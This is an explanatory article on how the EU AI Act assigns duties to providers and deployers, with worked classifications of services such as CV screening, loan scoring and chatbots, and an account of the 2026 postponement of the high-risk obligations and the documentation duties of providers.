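# Explainability, human oversight and accountability for AI services under the EU AI Act

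## What does the EU AI Act regulate, and who carries its duties?

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) sets the European Union's rules for selling and using artificial intelligence systems. The European Commission proposed it in 2021, the European Parliament and the Council (which represents the member states' governments) adopted it in 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring. It allows high-risk systems, such as software that scores borrowers or screens job applicants, but only under heavy duties. It requires disclosure for chatbots and some other systems, and imposes few or no duties for most AI software.

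The European Commission's public overview, *AI Act*, justifies the law on the grounds that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system produced a particular decision or prediction. This makes it hard to tell whether an employer or a benefits office has treated someone unfairly. Much of what the Act requires of high-risk systems addresses this problem: records of how the system works, a person able to overrule it, and a named firm that answers for it.

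Under the Act, an "AI system" infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Software that only executes rules written entirely by people falls outside the definition. For example, a model that learned from a bank's past loans which borrowers tend to repay is generally an AI system, but a program that only applies a checklist written by the bank's staff is not.

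### Product-safety law, applied to decisions

The EU regulates high-risk AI systems in much the same way as lifts, toys and medical devices. The recitals of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), which give the reasons for its articles, tie the rules for these systems to the New Legislative Framework, the EU's common rules for putting products on the market. Under that framework, a manufacturer must show that its product meets the legal requirements before selling it, in many cases through a check that it carries out itself. The manufacturer keeps a technical file and puts the CE marking on the product. National authorities inspect products later and can have them withdrawn. High-risk AI goes through the same steps, and a provider can break the law even if nobody has been harmed.

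What a firm owes depends on two things: what the system is for, and what part the firm plays in supplying or using it.

The first of these is the intended purpose, meaning the use the provider intends for the system, including the context and conditions of use. The provider specifies this purpose in the instructions for use, the sales material and public statements, and the technical documentation. The same model can therefore be subject to quite different duties depending on its stated purpose. A language model attracts few duties if its provider sells it for polishing the tone of finished letters, but it becomes a high-risk system if the provider sells it for ranking CVs.

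This gives the provider considerable influence over its own obligations and a reason to understate what its product is for. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would count high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as good for almost anything and does not consistently exclude those uses. Excluding them in the terms of service does not help if the provider's examples or marketing promote them. The provider still classifies the system, supervised by a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks AI systems. The guidelines are a draft, and even the final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative reading of the Act.

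The product model fits some AI better than others. Most of the danger in a badly made lift comes from the lift itself, whereas the danger in a credit score comes partly from the model and partly from where the bank sets the cut-off, whether anyone looks at the file, and what happens when an applicant objects. The seller controls little of what the bank does. The legislature therefore placed duties on the professional user as well as the maker, and left existing law on data protection, consumer protection, employment and discrimination in force alongside the Act.

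### Provider, deployer, affected person

For example, a bank buys a credit-scoring system from a vendor, uses it, and refuses an applicant. The vendor is the provider, the bank is the deployer, and the applicant is the affected person.

The amended Act defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for the system (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act). If the vendor hired a contractor to build the scoring model and sells the result under the vendor's brand, the vendor is the provider. The legislature wanted one identifiable person to take responsibility for each high-risk system, whoever designed it, which is sensible when software passes through several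 hands before it reaches a customer.

A deployer is a person or body, including a public authority, that uses an AI system under its authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. The bank is therefore the deployer, rather than the loan officer, who works under the bank's authority. Someone who asks a chatbot to plan their own holiday has no deployer's duties.

The Act uses the term "operator" for those who carry duties: providers, deployers, importers, distributors, product manufacturers and the EU representatives of foreign providers. The loan applicant is an affected person, not an operator, and has some rights under the Act but no duties. Those rights include a right to complain to an authority. Applicants have no contract with the vendor and may never learn its name, so in practice they deal with the bank.

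A firm can be both provider and deployer. "Putting into service" includes supplying a system for one's own use, so a bank that builds its own scoring model and runs it on its own customers has both sets of duties. The supervision rules in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, refer to deployers that are "also the provider". A bank that only bought its system can also become a provider, for instance by putting its own brand on it.

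The Act applies to any provider that places a system on the EU market or puts one into service there, wherever the provider is based, and to deployers established or located in the EU. It also applies to providers and deployers in other countries when their system's output is used in the EU. The legislature added this last rule to stop firms from avoiding the Act by outsourcing. Otherwise, a European company could send its customers' data to a contractor abroad, have the contractor run a high-risk system there, and take back only the results, without the system ever entering the EU.

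The reach of this route is not quite clear. The recital refers to output *intended* for use in the Union, whereas Article 2 requires only that the output is used there. If a client forwards a foreign firm's score to a European branch without telling the firm, the firm would be covered under Article 2's wording but perhaps not under the recital's. The wider reading is better supported because the article is the binding text, although courts do use recitals to interpret articles.

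The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, or to those developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Free and open-source systems are also exempt, unless someone markets them or puts them into service as high-risk systems.

### Three things called explainability

"Explainability" appears in the recitals of the 2024 Act, in a list of non-binding ethical principles that an expert group drew up for the Commission in 2019. The binding duties that people discuss under this name are in three articles and concern different readers.

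Article 11 requires the provider of a high-risk system to draw up a technical file and keep it up to date, so that the authorities can check whether the system complies with the Act. The file covers the system's capabilities and limitations, its algorithms and data, how the provider trained and tested it, and how the provider manages its risks. In the credit case the vendor writes the file, and nothing in Article 11 entitles the applicant to see it.

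Article 13 requires the provider to give the deployer a system whose output the deployer can interpret, together with instructions for use. The European Union explained in the recitals that some systems are opaque and complex, and that deployers need help to meet their own obligations. The bank's staff should be able to understand how the scoring system works, where it is weak and what a given score means. They do not need the vendor's training records for that.

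Article 86 lets affected persons obtain explanations of individual decisions based on Annex III systems, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, an online edition of the law. Annex III is the Act's list of high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring. In the case of credit scoring, the bank owes the applicant the explanation. This explanation covers one decision about one person, whereas Articles 11 and 13 deal with a system in general.

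It is easy to satisfy one of these duties and fail another. A vendor can give an inspector flawless documentation for a model whose scores the bank's staff cannot understand. Even if the staff do understand the scores, the bank may still send an applicant a refusal that explains nothing. The duties are nevertheless connected, because a bank that gets only a bare number from the vendor's system will struggle to explain to anyone how the system produced it.

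### When the duties begin

The Act takes effect in stages. The legislature originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for stand-alone high-risk systems (those listed in Annex III) and 2 August 2027 for high-risk systems in products already covered by their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices and toys. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone both dates. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council followed on 29 June. The presidents of the two institutions signed Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (the Digital Omnibus on AI) on 8 July. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline for Annex III systems.

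The dates below combine the amended Act with the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy and the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models; national and EU governance |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including disclosure duties for chatbots and deepfakes |
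| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for Annex III high-risk systems (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products (originally 2 August 2027) |

In the amendment's recitals, the European Union attributed the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and official guidance, and to member states that had been slow to set up their authorities and their arrangements for conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the requirements. It argued that the added compliance costs of keeping the 2026 date would have outweighed the benefits. The complaint about standards was fair. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing that its staff updated in October 2026, reports only one published standard for high-risk systems.

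The legislature did not suggest in this reasoning that the duties were mistaken, and it stated that the level of protection should stay the same. However, people who apply for loans or jobs before December 2027 will not have the postponed protections. The amendment directs the Commission to have supporting measures in place in good time, but it does not guarantee that the standards will be ready, and the duties start on fixed dates even if the standards are late.

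The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III of the Act, which contain the classification rules, the requirements for high-risk systems and the obligations of providers and deployers. Until 2 December 2027, the vendor and the bank in the credit case have no duties under those sections, although data-protection law already applies to them. Article 86 is not in the postponed sections, which makes it harder to determine when it starts to apply.

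### Systems already on the market

Many high-risk systems will not have to comply even after December 2027. Under Article 111(2), if a high-risk system was on the market or in service before the starting date, the Act applies to its operators only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. The 2024 version set the cut-off at 2 August 2026. The amendment ties it to the new starting dates, so providers of Annex III systems gained sixteen more months to bring a system to market under the old conditions.

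The amendment's recitals also treat all units of the same type and model as one system, dated from when the provider lawfully placed the first unit on the EU market. If a vendor sells its scoring system to one bank in November 2027, it may sell the same type and model to a second bank in 2029 without either the vendor or the second bank taking on the high-risk duties, provided the design stays the same. A significant change to the design brings in all of the provider's duties, including the conformity assessment.

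This creates an incentive to launch before the deadline and then leave the design alone. It is hard to say how many firms will find that worthwhile. Credit models become less accurate as the economy and borrowers change, so lenders refit them on newer data. Neither the amended article nor its recital contains a test for when a design change is significant, so it is uncertain whether a routine refit would end the exemption. The nearest defined term in the Act is "substantial modification", a change that the provider did not plan for in the initial conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. This definition is hard to apply here because a system that predates the duties may never have had that assessment.

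Providers and deployers of high-risk systems that were on the market before the duties began must comply by 2 August 2030 if the systems are meant for public authorities, even if the design has not changed. A private bank's old scoring system has no such deadline. The 2030 date was already in the 2024 Act, and in the Official Journal it is part of the rule on these older systems. The law firm Cooley instead lists it as a new, extended deadline for high-risk systems meant for public authorities in general. If a benefits office buys a type of system in 2028 that is new to the market, the duties bind the office and its supplier from the first day.

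## Which tier does an AI service fall into, and what does each tier require?

A provider determines a service's tier by comparing the service's intended purpose with three lists in the Act. Article 5 lists banned practices, Annex III lists the uses that make a stand-alone system high-risk, and Article 50 lists situations in which someone must disclose that AI is involved. If a service is on none of these lists, the Act imposes hardly any duties. A service can also be on more than one list. For example, a chatbot that assesses borrowers is high-risk and must also tell people that they are dealing with a machine.

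### Banned practices

Human review and documentation cannot make a practice banned by Article 5 lawful. Three of the bans cover practices similar to ones that banks, employers and public bodies might want to use.

The ban on social scoring covers systems that evaluate or classify people over a period of time based on their social behaviour or personal characteristics. In the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces, the ban applies where the score leads to unfavourable treatment in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or to unfavourable treatment that is unjustified or out of proportion to the behaviour. It applies to private firms as well as governments. A benefits office that cut payments to people with many parking fines would be much more likely to break the ban than a bank that scores applicants on how they repaid earlier loans, because the bank's data comes from the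 same setting as its decision.

Many scores fall between those two. The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification describe a system that uses demographic, behavioural and financial data to predict fraud or long-term dependency among people seeking social housing or unemployment benefits. They classify the system as high-risk, and so permitted, provided that it is not prohibited social scoring. The example includes no test for telling the difference, so the provider has to work out whether it may sell the product with heavy paperwork or not at all.

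Article 5 also bans systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies when the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The distortion can be the aim or only the effect, so good intentions are no defence. Suppose a lender's software learned to recognise people in financial distress and offered them expensive loans when they were most likely to accept. If borrowers ended up in serious debt, the lender could well have broken the ban. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* puts lawful persuasion out of scope, so ordinary salesmanship is safer.

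The ban on inferring emotions applies in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. A call centre may therefore use software to detect boredom or irritation in its customers' voices, but not in its agents'. If the software gauges customers' satisfaction from the tone, pitch and volume of their voices, the European Commission classifies it as high-risk, because point 1 of Annex III covers emotion recognition. This applies whether the call centre uses the results for statistics or to pass angry callers to a person. Because both voices are on the same call, a lawful system has to exclude the agent's voice from the analysis.

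The legislature justified the ban partly by the imbalance of power at work and in education. A customer can end a call more freely, although someone whose bank account has just been frozen may not feel able to.

The Act defines an "emotion recognition system" as one that uses biometric data, such as a person's voice, face or typing rhythm. A tool that sorts customers' emails by how angry the text sounds does not use biometric data, so it is not high-risk on this ground. Employees' emails are harder to classify because the ban on inferring emotions at work does not mention biometric data, although the recital explaining it does.

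The other bans in the 2024 Act concern manipulative techniques, predicting crime from profiling alone, scraping images to build facial recognition databases, deducing traits such as religion from biometric data, and live biometric identification by police in public places. The 2026 amendment added bans concerning non-consensual sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the new bans by selling a system meant to produce such material, or one that foreseeably and repeatably produces it and lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks them only by using a system to produce such material. A marketing agency can therefore make ordinary advertisements with an image generator that lacks reasonable safeguards, even if the company that sold the generator has broken the law.

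*Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the bans require a case-by-case assessment. The Commission published guidelines on the bans in February 2025, but they are not binding. A service that Article 5 does not ban may still be unlawful under other legislation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* gives the example of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law.

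### High-risk uses in services

Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A system is not high-risk merely because somebody uses it in one of these areas. Its intended purpose has to match a use that the annex names, and the list is closed unless the Commission amends it. (AI that serves as a safety component in a regulated product, such as a medical device, can become high-risk by a separate route under Article 6(1).)

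The table sets the uses that matter most for services beside examples that the European Commission would keep out of the high-risk tier.

| Area | High-risk uses | Example that stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Education | Deciding admission; evaluating learning outcomes; assessing the appropriate level of education; detecting prohibited behaviour by students | Sorting applications by the grade applied for |
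| Employment | Recruiting and selecting people; deciding on terms of work, promotion or dismissal; allocating tasks by behaviour or traits; monitoring and evaluating performance | Helping applicants tailor their own CVs |
| Public benefits | Evaluating eligibility for essential benefits and services; granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming them | Working out which office should handle an application |
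| Credit | Evaluating a person's creditworthiness or establishing a credit score | Valuing only the collateral for a loan |
| Life and health insurance | Assessing risk and setting prices for individuals | Checking whether a health-insurance claim is valid |
| Emergency calls | Evaluating and classifying calls; dispatching or prioritising first responders; triaging emergency patients | Transcribing a poor-quality call without classifying it |

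The Commission reads several of these uses broadly. A recruitment system is high-risk if it appreciably influences the choice of candidate, for instance by drawing up a shortlist. "Employment" also includes access to self-employment, so an AI system that ranks self-employed tradespeople for a platform's customers is high-risk. A delivery app that suggests areas where demand will be high is doing everyday management, which is not high-risk, if couriers are free to ignore the advice, the platform keeps no record of who followed it, and ignoring it does not reduce their access to work.

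The Act's main duties apply to high-risk systems. The provider must manage the system's risks, control the quality of its data, document the system, design it for human oversight and put it through a conformity assessment. The deployer must follow the instructions for use and assign suitable people to oversee the system. Some deployers must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before using the system. According to the commentary *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, these deployers include public authorities and firms that evaluate creditworthiness or set insurance prices.

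### The exemption for limited tasks

A system can match an Annex III use and still escape the high-risk tier. Under Article 6(3), the provider may exempt it if the system does one of four limited jobs, which the European Commission illustrates as follows:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as checking an applicant's professional membership against an official register and returning "confirmed" or "not confirmed".
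- It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete, such as the wording of a promotion report after the manager has settled the ratings.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews the matter. An example is a quality check on benefit decisions that officials have already made.
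- It performs a preparatory task, such as giving a benefits officer the relevant legal provisions without analysing the case.

Meeting one condition is enough, and the provider does not have to prove separately that the risk is low. But the Commission wants providers to interpret the conditions narrowly, since they create exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. Software that files the documents in a visa application under fixed headings can qualify, but not if it also labels them "useful" or "less useful", because those labels are value judgements that could affect the decision.

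The exemption is never available for a system that profiles people. Profiling, a term the Act takes from the GDPR, is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work, economic situation, health or reliability. Ranking job applicants or predicting who will repay a loan is profiling, but grouping people by age or height is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve any judgement or prediction about them. The rule covers profiling of anyone, not just applicants, so in one of the Commission's examples, a tool that looks for inconsistencies in hiring decisions loses the exemption because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

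This rule leaves the exemption mostly to tools that support a decision without assessing the person concerned. Even for these tools, some of the Commission's examples are generous. It would exempt software that summarises medical reports for an official who grants or refuses healthcare benefits, because the official must review the relevant information in the reports before deciding. But an office buys such software so that its staff have less to read, and if the official relies on a summary that omits a diagnosis, the software can change the outcome. The Commission would classify a chatbot as high-risk if it answered an official's legal questions about an individual case, because the answers would materially influence the decision. A missing diagnosis seems likely to influence the decision as much as a mistaken point of law.

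A provider that uses the exemption must document its assessment before it sells the system or puts it into service, and must register the system in an EU database. The Commission expects the assessment to cover the system's intended purpose, its matching Annex III use, the condition that exempts it, and why it does not profile anyone. National authorities can demand this assessment. The exemption also frees the deployer from its high-risk duties, so a bank or benefits office depends on its vendor's assessment. The Commission encourages buyers to check the database.

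### Human reviewers, general-purpose assistants and agents

The European Commission published its draft classification guidelines on 19 May 2026, after the 2 February deadline in Article 6(5). According to the compliance-software vendor Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, the Commission extended the consultation deadline from 23 June to 23 July and promised to adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year. No final version appears to have come out by early December 2026, so providers are still working from the draft.

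According to the European Commission, adding a human reviewer does not lower a system's tier. Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, and software that ranks job applicants has the same purpose whether or not a recruiter approves the ranking. Article 14 requires human oversight of every high-risk system, so if oversight took a system out of the high-risk tier, any provider that met this requirement would be exempt from the others.

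Human involvement can still matter as evidence for the Article 6(3) exemption. If an official reads the whole file and makes an independent judgement, this may help to show that the software does only preparatory work. A formal right to review is not enough. In one of the Commission's examples, a background-check tool labels job applicants "high risk", and employers may put those applicants aside before anyone reads their files. In practice the label largely determines who advances, even though the process officially includes human review.

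The draft's rule on products marketed as suitable for almost any purpose would make many general-purpose assistants high-risk. The law firm Hogan Lovells calls this "a very significant expansion" of the high-risk rules, which could affect both providers and deployers of chatbots and agents. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, notes that many providers expressly advertise their products for recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions.

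The legal basis for the Commission's reading is open to argument. Intended purpose depends on what the provider specifies, and the Act has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for uses outside it. The Commission acknowledges this distinction in its draft, but then says that a general system will count as high-risk particularly where high-risk uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable, which makes foreseeability part of the test for intended purpose. In the Commission's favour, a company that advertises an assistant for every office task has chosen to describe its purpose that broadly. The Commission's reading is most convincing where the marketing mentions recruitment or lending, and least convincing where the provider has not discussed them.

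The Commission also addresses agents, which are AI systems that can carry out linked actions and coordinate with one another. If several components together materially influence a decision about a person, it would classify them as one system. For example, a recruitment service might use one agent to extract qualifications from CVs, another to compare them with the job description and a third to draft a shortlist. The extraction agent might qualify for the exemption on its own, but not as part of this chain. Without this rule, a provider could split a high-risk system into small modules and exempt some of them. A component stays outside the combined system only if it is genuinely separable and does not contribute to outputs that materially influence the individual case.

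### Disclosure duties

Article 50 divides its duties between the provider, which can build disclosure into a system, and the deployer, which decides how to use the system and its output.

| Situation | Who owes the duty | What they must do | Main exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| A system interacts directly with people | Provider | Design it so that people learn they are dealing with AI | This is already obvious to a reasonably observant person |
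| A system generates synthetic audio, images, video or text | Provider | Mark the output as artificial in a machine-readable form | The system only assists with standard editing or does not substantially alter the input |
| A system recognises emotions or sorts people by biometric data | Deployer | Tell the people exposed to it | The law permits the system for detecting or investigating crime |
| A system produces a deepfake | Deployer | Disclose that the content is artificial | Evidently artistic or satirical works need only a less intrusive notice |
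| A system writes text published to inform the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | Disclose that AI generated it | A person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility |

The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. If a bank publishes a realistic artificial video of its chief executive, the provider of the video generator must mark the file so that software can detect that it is artificial, and the bank must tell viewers that it is. The two duties cover different failures, since a viewer may never notice the machine-readable mark and the bank's caption may disappear when somebody copies the clip. In the 2026 amendment, the European Union gave providers four extra months to introduce the marking if their generative systems were already on the market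 before 2 August 2026.

The vendor of a customer-service chatbot must disclose that the chatbot is a machine, unless the bank built it and is therefore also the provider. A bank that bought the chatbot and hid the vendor's notice would not obviously break this part of Article 50, but it could breach consumer law by misleading its customers.

None of these duties requires anyone to explain how a system reached its answer. For example, a customer learns that a chatbot is involved, but not why it refused a refund.

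### Everything else

Most AI software, such as spam filters, stock forecasts and tools for drafting routine letters, is neither banned nor high-risk. If Article 50 does not apply either, the Act requires little more than promoting AI literacy, the skills and knowledge people need to use AI in an informed way and recognise its risks. This duty, set out in Article 4, applies to providers and deployers of AI systems in every tier.

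The European Union weakened the AI literacy duty in Article 4 in 2026. The article previously required providers and deployers to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and others who operate AI for them. They must now take measures "to support the development" of that literacy, and the article expressly does not require them to guarantee a specific level for any individual. The measures must still take account of people's training and experience, the context of use and the people affected.

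The legislature defended the change as relief from a burden, particularly for small firms. The old wording was already fairly soft because it required only a best effort, but it did set the goal that staff should know enough. An employer that offers a short general course can now more easily argue that it has complied, even if its staff learn little. Deployers of high-risk systems must separately assign oversight to competent, trained people, so the weaker wording matters most for services outside that tier.

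### Six services classified

The classifications below follow the same steps: check the bans, look for a match in Annex III, see whether the exemption applies, and add any disclosure duty. They rely on the interpretation in the European Commission's draft, which may still change.

#### CV screening

A tool that ranks CVs for an employer is high-risk, even if recruiters can override every ranking. Annex III lists the analysis and filtering of job applications as a high-risk use, and the exemption from high-risk status does not apply because the tool profiles candidates by estimating how well they would do the job. Article 5 does not prohibit ranking CVs, but its ban on emotion recognition in the workplace could cover a tool that also inferred candidates' emotions from video interviews. Software that only copies details from CVs into a database for recruiters to search could be exempt, but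 its provider would still have to register it.

#### Loan scoring

A system that predicts whether people will repay a consumer loan or mortgage matches the credit entry in Annex III. It also profiles them, so it cannot be exempt. It remains high-risk even if a credit agency runs it and passes the scores to a bank. The entry does not cover systems that score companies, or software that only sets interest rates, even if that software uses a credit score as an input. If one integrated system assesses the borrower and sets the rate, the whole system is high-risk.

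The Commission would also leave out systems that assess people only for services it regards as non-essential, such as travel loans and premium credit cards. This is questionable, because the entry refers to the creditworthiness of natural persons in general and expressly excepts only the detection of financial fraud. The Commission bases its narrower reading on a recital and on the title of the area, which refers to "essential private services". Yet elsewhere in the draft, when it discusses systems that banks also use to calculate their capital requirements, it insists that fraud detection is the only ground for leaving the entry. A lender that relies on the travel-loan example takes a legal risk, and would have to show that it does not also use the system for essential credit.

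#### Fraud detection

A fraud detector's tier depends on what it decides. A bank's tool for spotting forged income statements falls outside the high-risk tier under the Act's express exception for fraud detection, provided that detecting fraud is its main purpose. This holds even if the bank uses the result when assessing the applicant's creditworthiness.

Benefits offices have no such exception for fraud detection. Software that flags sickness benefit claims as possibly fraudulent is high-risk even when a caseworker investigates every flag, because a flag can delay or suspend the payment. The entry for life and health insurance has no fraud exception either, but it doesn't cover a fraud detector that is a separate system from the insurer's pricing software.

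The exception for banks leaves a gap. An applicant whom a fraud detector wrongly flags does not get the protections of the high-risk tier, even though they may be refused a loan just like an applicant with a poor credit score.

#### Life-insurance pricing

A system that estimates an applicant's risk of death from age, health, family history and habits, and sets the premium accordingly, is high-risk because it matches a use listed in Annex III and profiles the applicant. The annex refers to "risk assessment and pricing", which could mean that a system must do both. The Commission considers either sufficient, since an insurer can refuse someone on the basis of the risk assessment alone. This reading fits the purpose of the rule better, because otherwise an insurer could avoid the high-risk tier by buying a separate system for each task. Software that helps to design new life-insurance products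 falls outside this category if it does not assess or price individual cases.

#### Motor-insurance pricing

A motor insurer might set premiums by tracking how sharply customers brake and how often they drive at night. This is profiling, and probably more intrusive than a life insurance questionnaire, but the system is not high-risk because Annex III covers only life and health insurance, and the Commission expressly excludes motor insurance. Profiling only removes an exemption from systems already listed in Annex III. The insurer must still meet its AI literacy duty and its GDPR obligations. If it began to raise premiums because of customers' social behaviour away from the road, it would also have to consider the ban on social scoring.

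The contrast with life insurance follows from the legislature's view of which services people most need, though someone who cannot get to work without a car may disagree. The Commission must review the list every year and can add uses that meet the Act's criteria.

#### A customer-service chatbot

A chatbot that answers questions about opening hours and lost cards matches nothing in Annex III, so its provider's only duties are to let customers know that it is an AI system and to mark the text it generates. The same is true if the chatbot helps people complete a loan application and tells them how particular answers might affect their chances, as long as it takes no part in the credit assessment.

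Extra features can change this result. If the chatbot answers the phone and infers anger from a caller's voice, it becomes an emotion recognition system and therefore high-risk, and the bank must inform callers. If it assesses whether callers can afford a loan, it is high-risk as a credit system. A provider has to repeat the classification each time it adds a feature.

### Can providers be trusted to classify themselves?

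In all six cases, the provider makes the first classification, and no authority has to approve it before the system goes on sale. Critics can fairly object that the provider has the most to gain from choosing a low tier. A wrong classification also deprives other people of protections. For example, if a recruitment tool is wrongly treated as exempt, the employer may see no need to assign anyone to oversee it, and rejected applicants may not learn that they could ask for an explanation.

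Self-classification can be defended because the provider must put its assessment in writing, and a market surveillance authority can request that document. The authority can also evaluate the system, order the provider to bring it into line with the high-risk rules, and impose penalties if the provider misclassified the system to avoid those rules. Prior approval of every system would take far more staff than the authorities are likely to have, and would delay many harmless tools.

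In November 2025 the Commission proposed to abolish the registration of exempt systems, the public part of this evidence, and keep only the duty to document the assessment. Authorities could still have asked for the document, but only if they knew the system existed. Parliament and the Council kept registration and reduced the information that providers must submit. In the amendment's recitals, the European Union called registration crucial for market surveillance and public accountability.

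Registration answers only part of the objection. It applies when a provider accepts that its system matches an Annex III use but claims the exemption. A provider that decides its system matches no Annex III use does not have to register it or write the assessment. For example, a company that sells software for scoring travel loans can rely on the Commission's draft to conclude that the credit entry does not apply, and the database will have no record of the system. An authority would probably learn of it only through a complaint, an inspection or the press. Mistakes about which systems Annex III covers are therefore harder to discover than mistakes about the exemption, and the Commission's draft is most open to dispute on borderline cases of coverage.

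## What must the provider of a high-risk system do to be accountable for it?

Suppose the vendor in the credit example starts designing a new scoring model now and plans to sell it to banks in 2028, after the high-risk duties begin. The Act makes the vendor accountable largely by requiring it to document what could go wrong, where the data came from, how it tested the model, and who in the company was responsible for what. Authorities can demand most of these records for ten years after the system goes on the market.

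Some of the articles below, including those on conformity assessment and incident reports, are outside the postponed sections of the Act. But they cover only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so the vendor probably has no duties under them before then.

### Risks and data

Article 9 requires the provider to manage risks for as long as the system is in use. The vendor identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, evaluates them, takes measures against them, and revises the analysis as evidence comes in from banks. It must also consider foreseeable misuse. If landlords could easily use the score to choose tenants, the vendor should analyse that risk even though it sells the system only for lending.

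The measures have an order of preference. Suppose the model underrates people who recently moved to the country because their credit files are short. The vendor must first try to fix this in the design, perhaps by training the model on other evidence of reliable payment. If some of the problem remains, the vendor adds controls where appropriate, such as withholding a score when a file contains too little information. It must also tell banks what they need to know about the weakness and, where appropriate, train their staff.

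The duty covers only risks that the vendor can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, so a bank's choice of cut-off is largely outside it. The remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable", in practice by the vendor. The vendor must also test the system before sale against metrics and thresholds that it set in advance, but Article 9 contains no figures. A vendor could therefore set a threshold that allows its model to pass even if it wrongly rejects reliable borrowers twice as often in one group as in another. An inspector could object, but could not cite a numerical limit in the Act.

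Under Article 10, the vendor must document the origin of its data, state what it assumes the data measure, and look for biases and gaps. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Loan records have a gap because they show repayment only for applicants whom banks accepted, and some of those refused would also have repaid. The vendor must also consider where banks will use the system, so data on Spanish borrowers may not be good enough for a model sold in Finland.

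To test a model for ethnic bias, a provider may need data on ethnic origin, which the GDPR specially protects. Article 4a allows providers to process such data for this purpose if no alternative, including synthetic or anonymised data, would work. They may not pass the data on, and must delete it when they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. In 2026, the EU amended the Act to extend this permission to deployers and to AI outside the high-risk tier, because biases can arise there too.

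The provider describes its risk management and data in the technical documentation. A market surveillance authority can also demand full access to the training, validation and testing data.

### The technical file and the logs

The provider must complete the technical file before selling the system. Annex IV, reproduced by Osborne Clarke, requires the file to state what the model optimises for, which trade-offs the provider made to meet the Act's requirements, how accurate the model is for particular groups, and which human oversight measures it needs. The file must also include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. An inspector should be able to tell from the file what a lending model was built to optimise, because a model built to maximise a bank's profit will treat some borrowers differently from one built to predict default.

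A national authority can obtain the file by making a reasoned request. Bodies that enforce anti-discrimination law can get it through the market surveillance authority if they need it for their work. The authority can obtain source code only if it needs the code to assess compliance and has already exhausted tests based on the data and documents or found them insufficient.

Logs supplement the general description in the technical file by recording what the system did on a particular day. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically, so that people can identify risks, monitor its operation and trace what happened. The Act specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, so a credit vendor must work out for itself which events are relevant.

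The vendor must keep any logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Authorities can request these logs. The bank must also keep the logs that it controls. The vendor must keep the technical file for ten years, so if an applicant complains eight months after a refusal, the vendor may still have all its design documents but no record of how the system handled that application.

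Janssen (2026) argues in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that a log cannot establish whether a person could have intervened, even if it records every action, its time and whether the system had permission for it. That depends on whether somebody had the authority and enough time to intervene. In the credit case, a log might show a score at 10:02 and a refusal at 10:03, but not whether the loan officer was allowed to overrule the score. The argument is sound for logs this bare, but Janssen concedes that it may be trivial if the logs firms keep already contain the missing information. Janssen plans to test this with three panels of experts but reports no results yet.

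### The quality management system

Under Article 17, the provider must have a quality management system, meaning written policies and procedures for building, testing and changing its products. These must cover data management, incident reporting and communication with authorities, and set out the responsibilities of management and staff. If the scoring model turns out to be biased, an authority can ask who approved the data, who signed off the tests and whether they followed the provider's rules. The provider must keep this documentation available to authorities for ten years.

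A bank that builds its own model counts as meeting most of Article 17 if it complies with the internal governance rules in EU financial services law. It must still meet the article's requirements on risk management, post-market monitoring and incident reporting.

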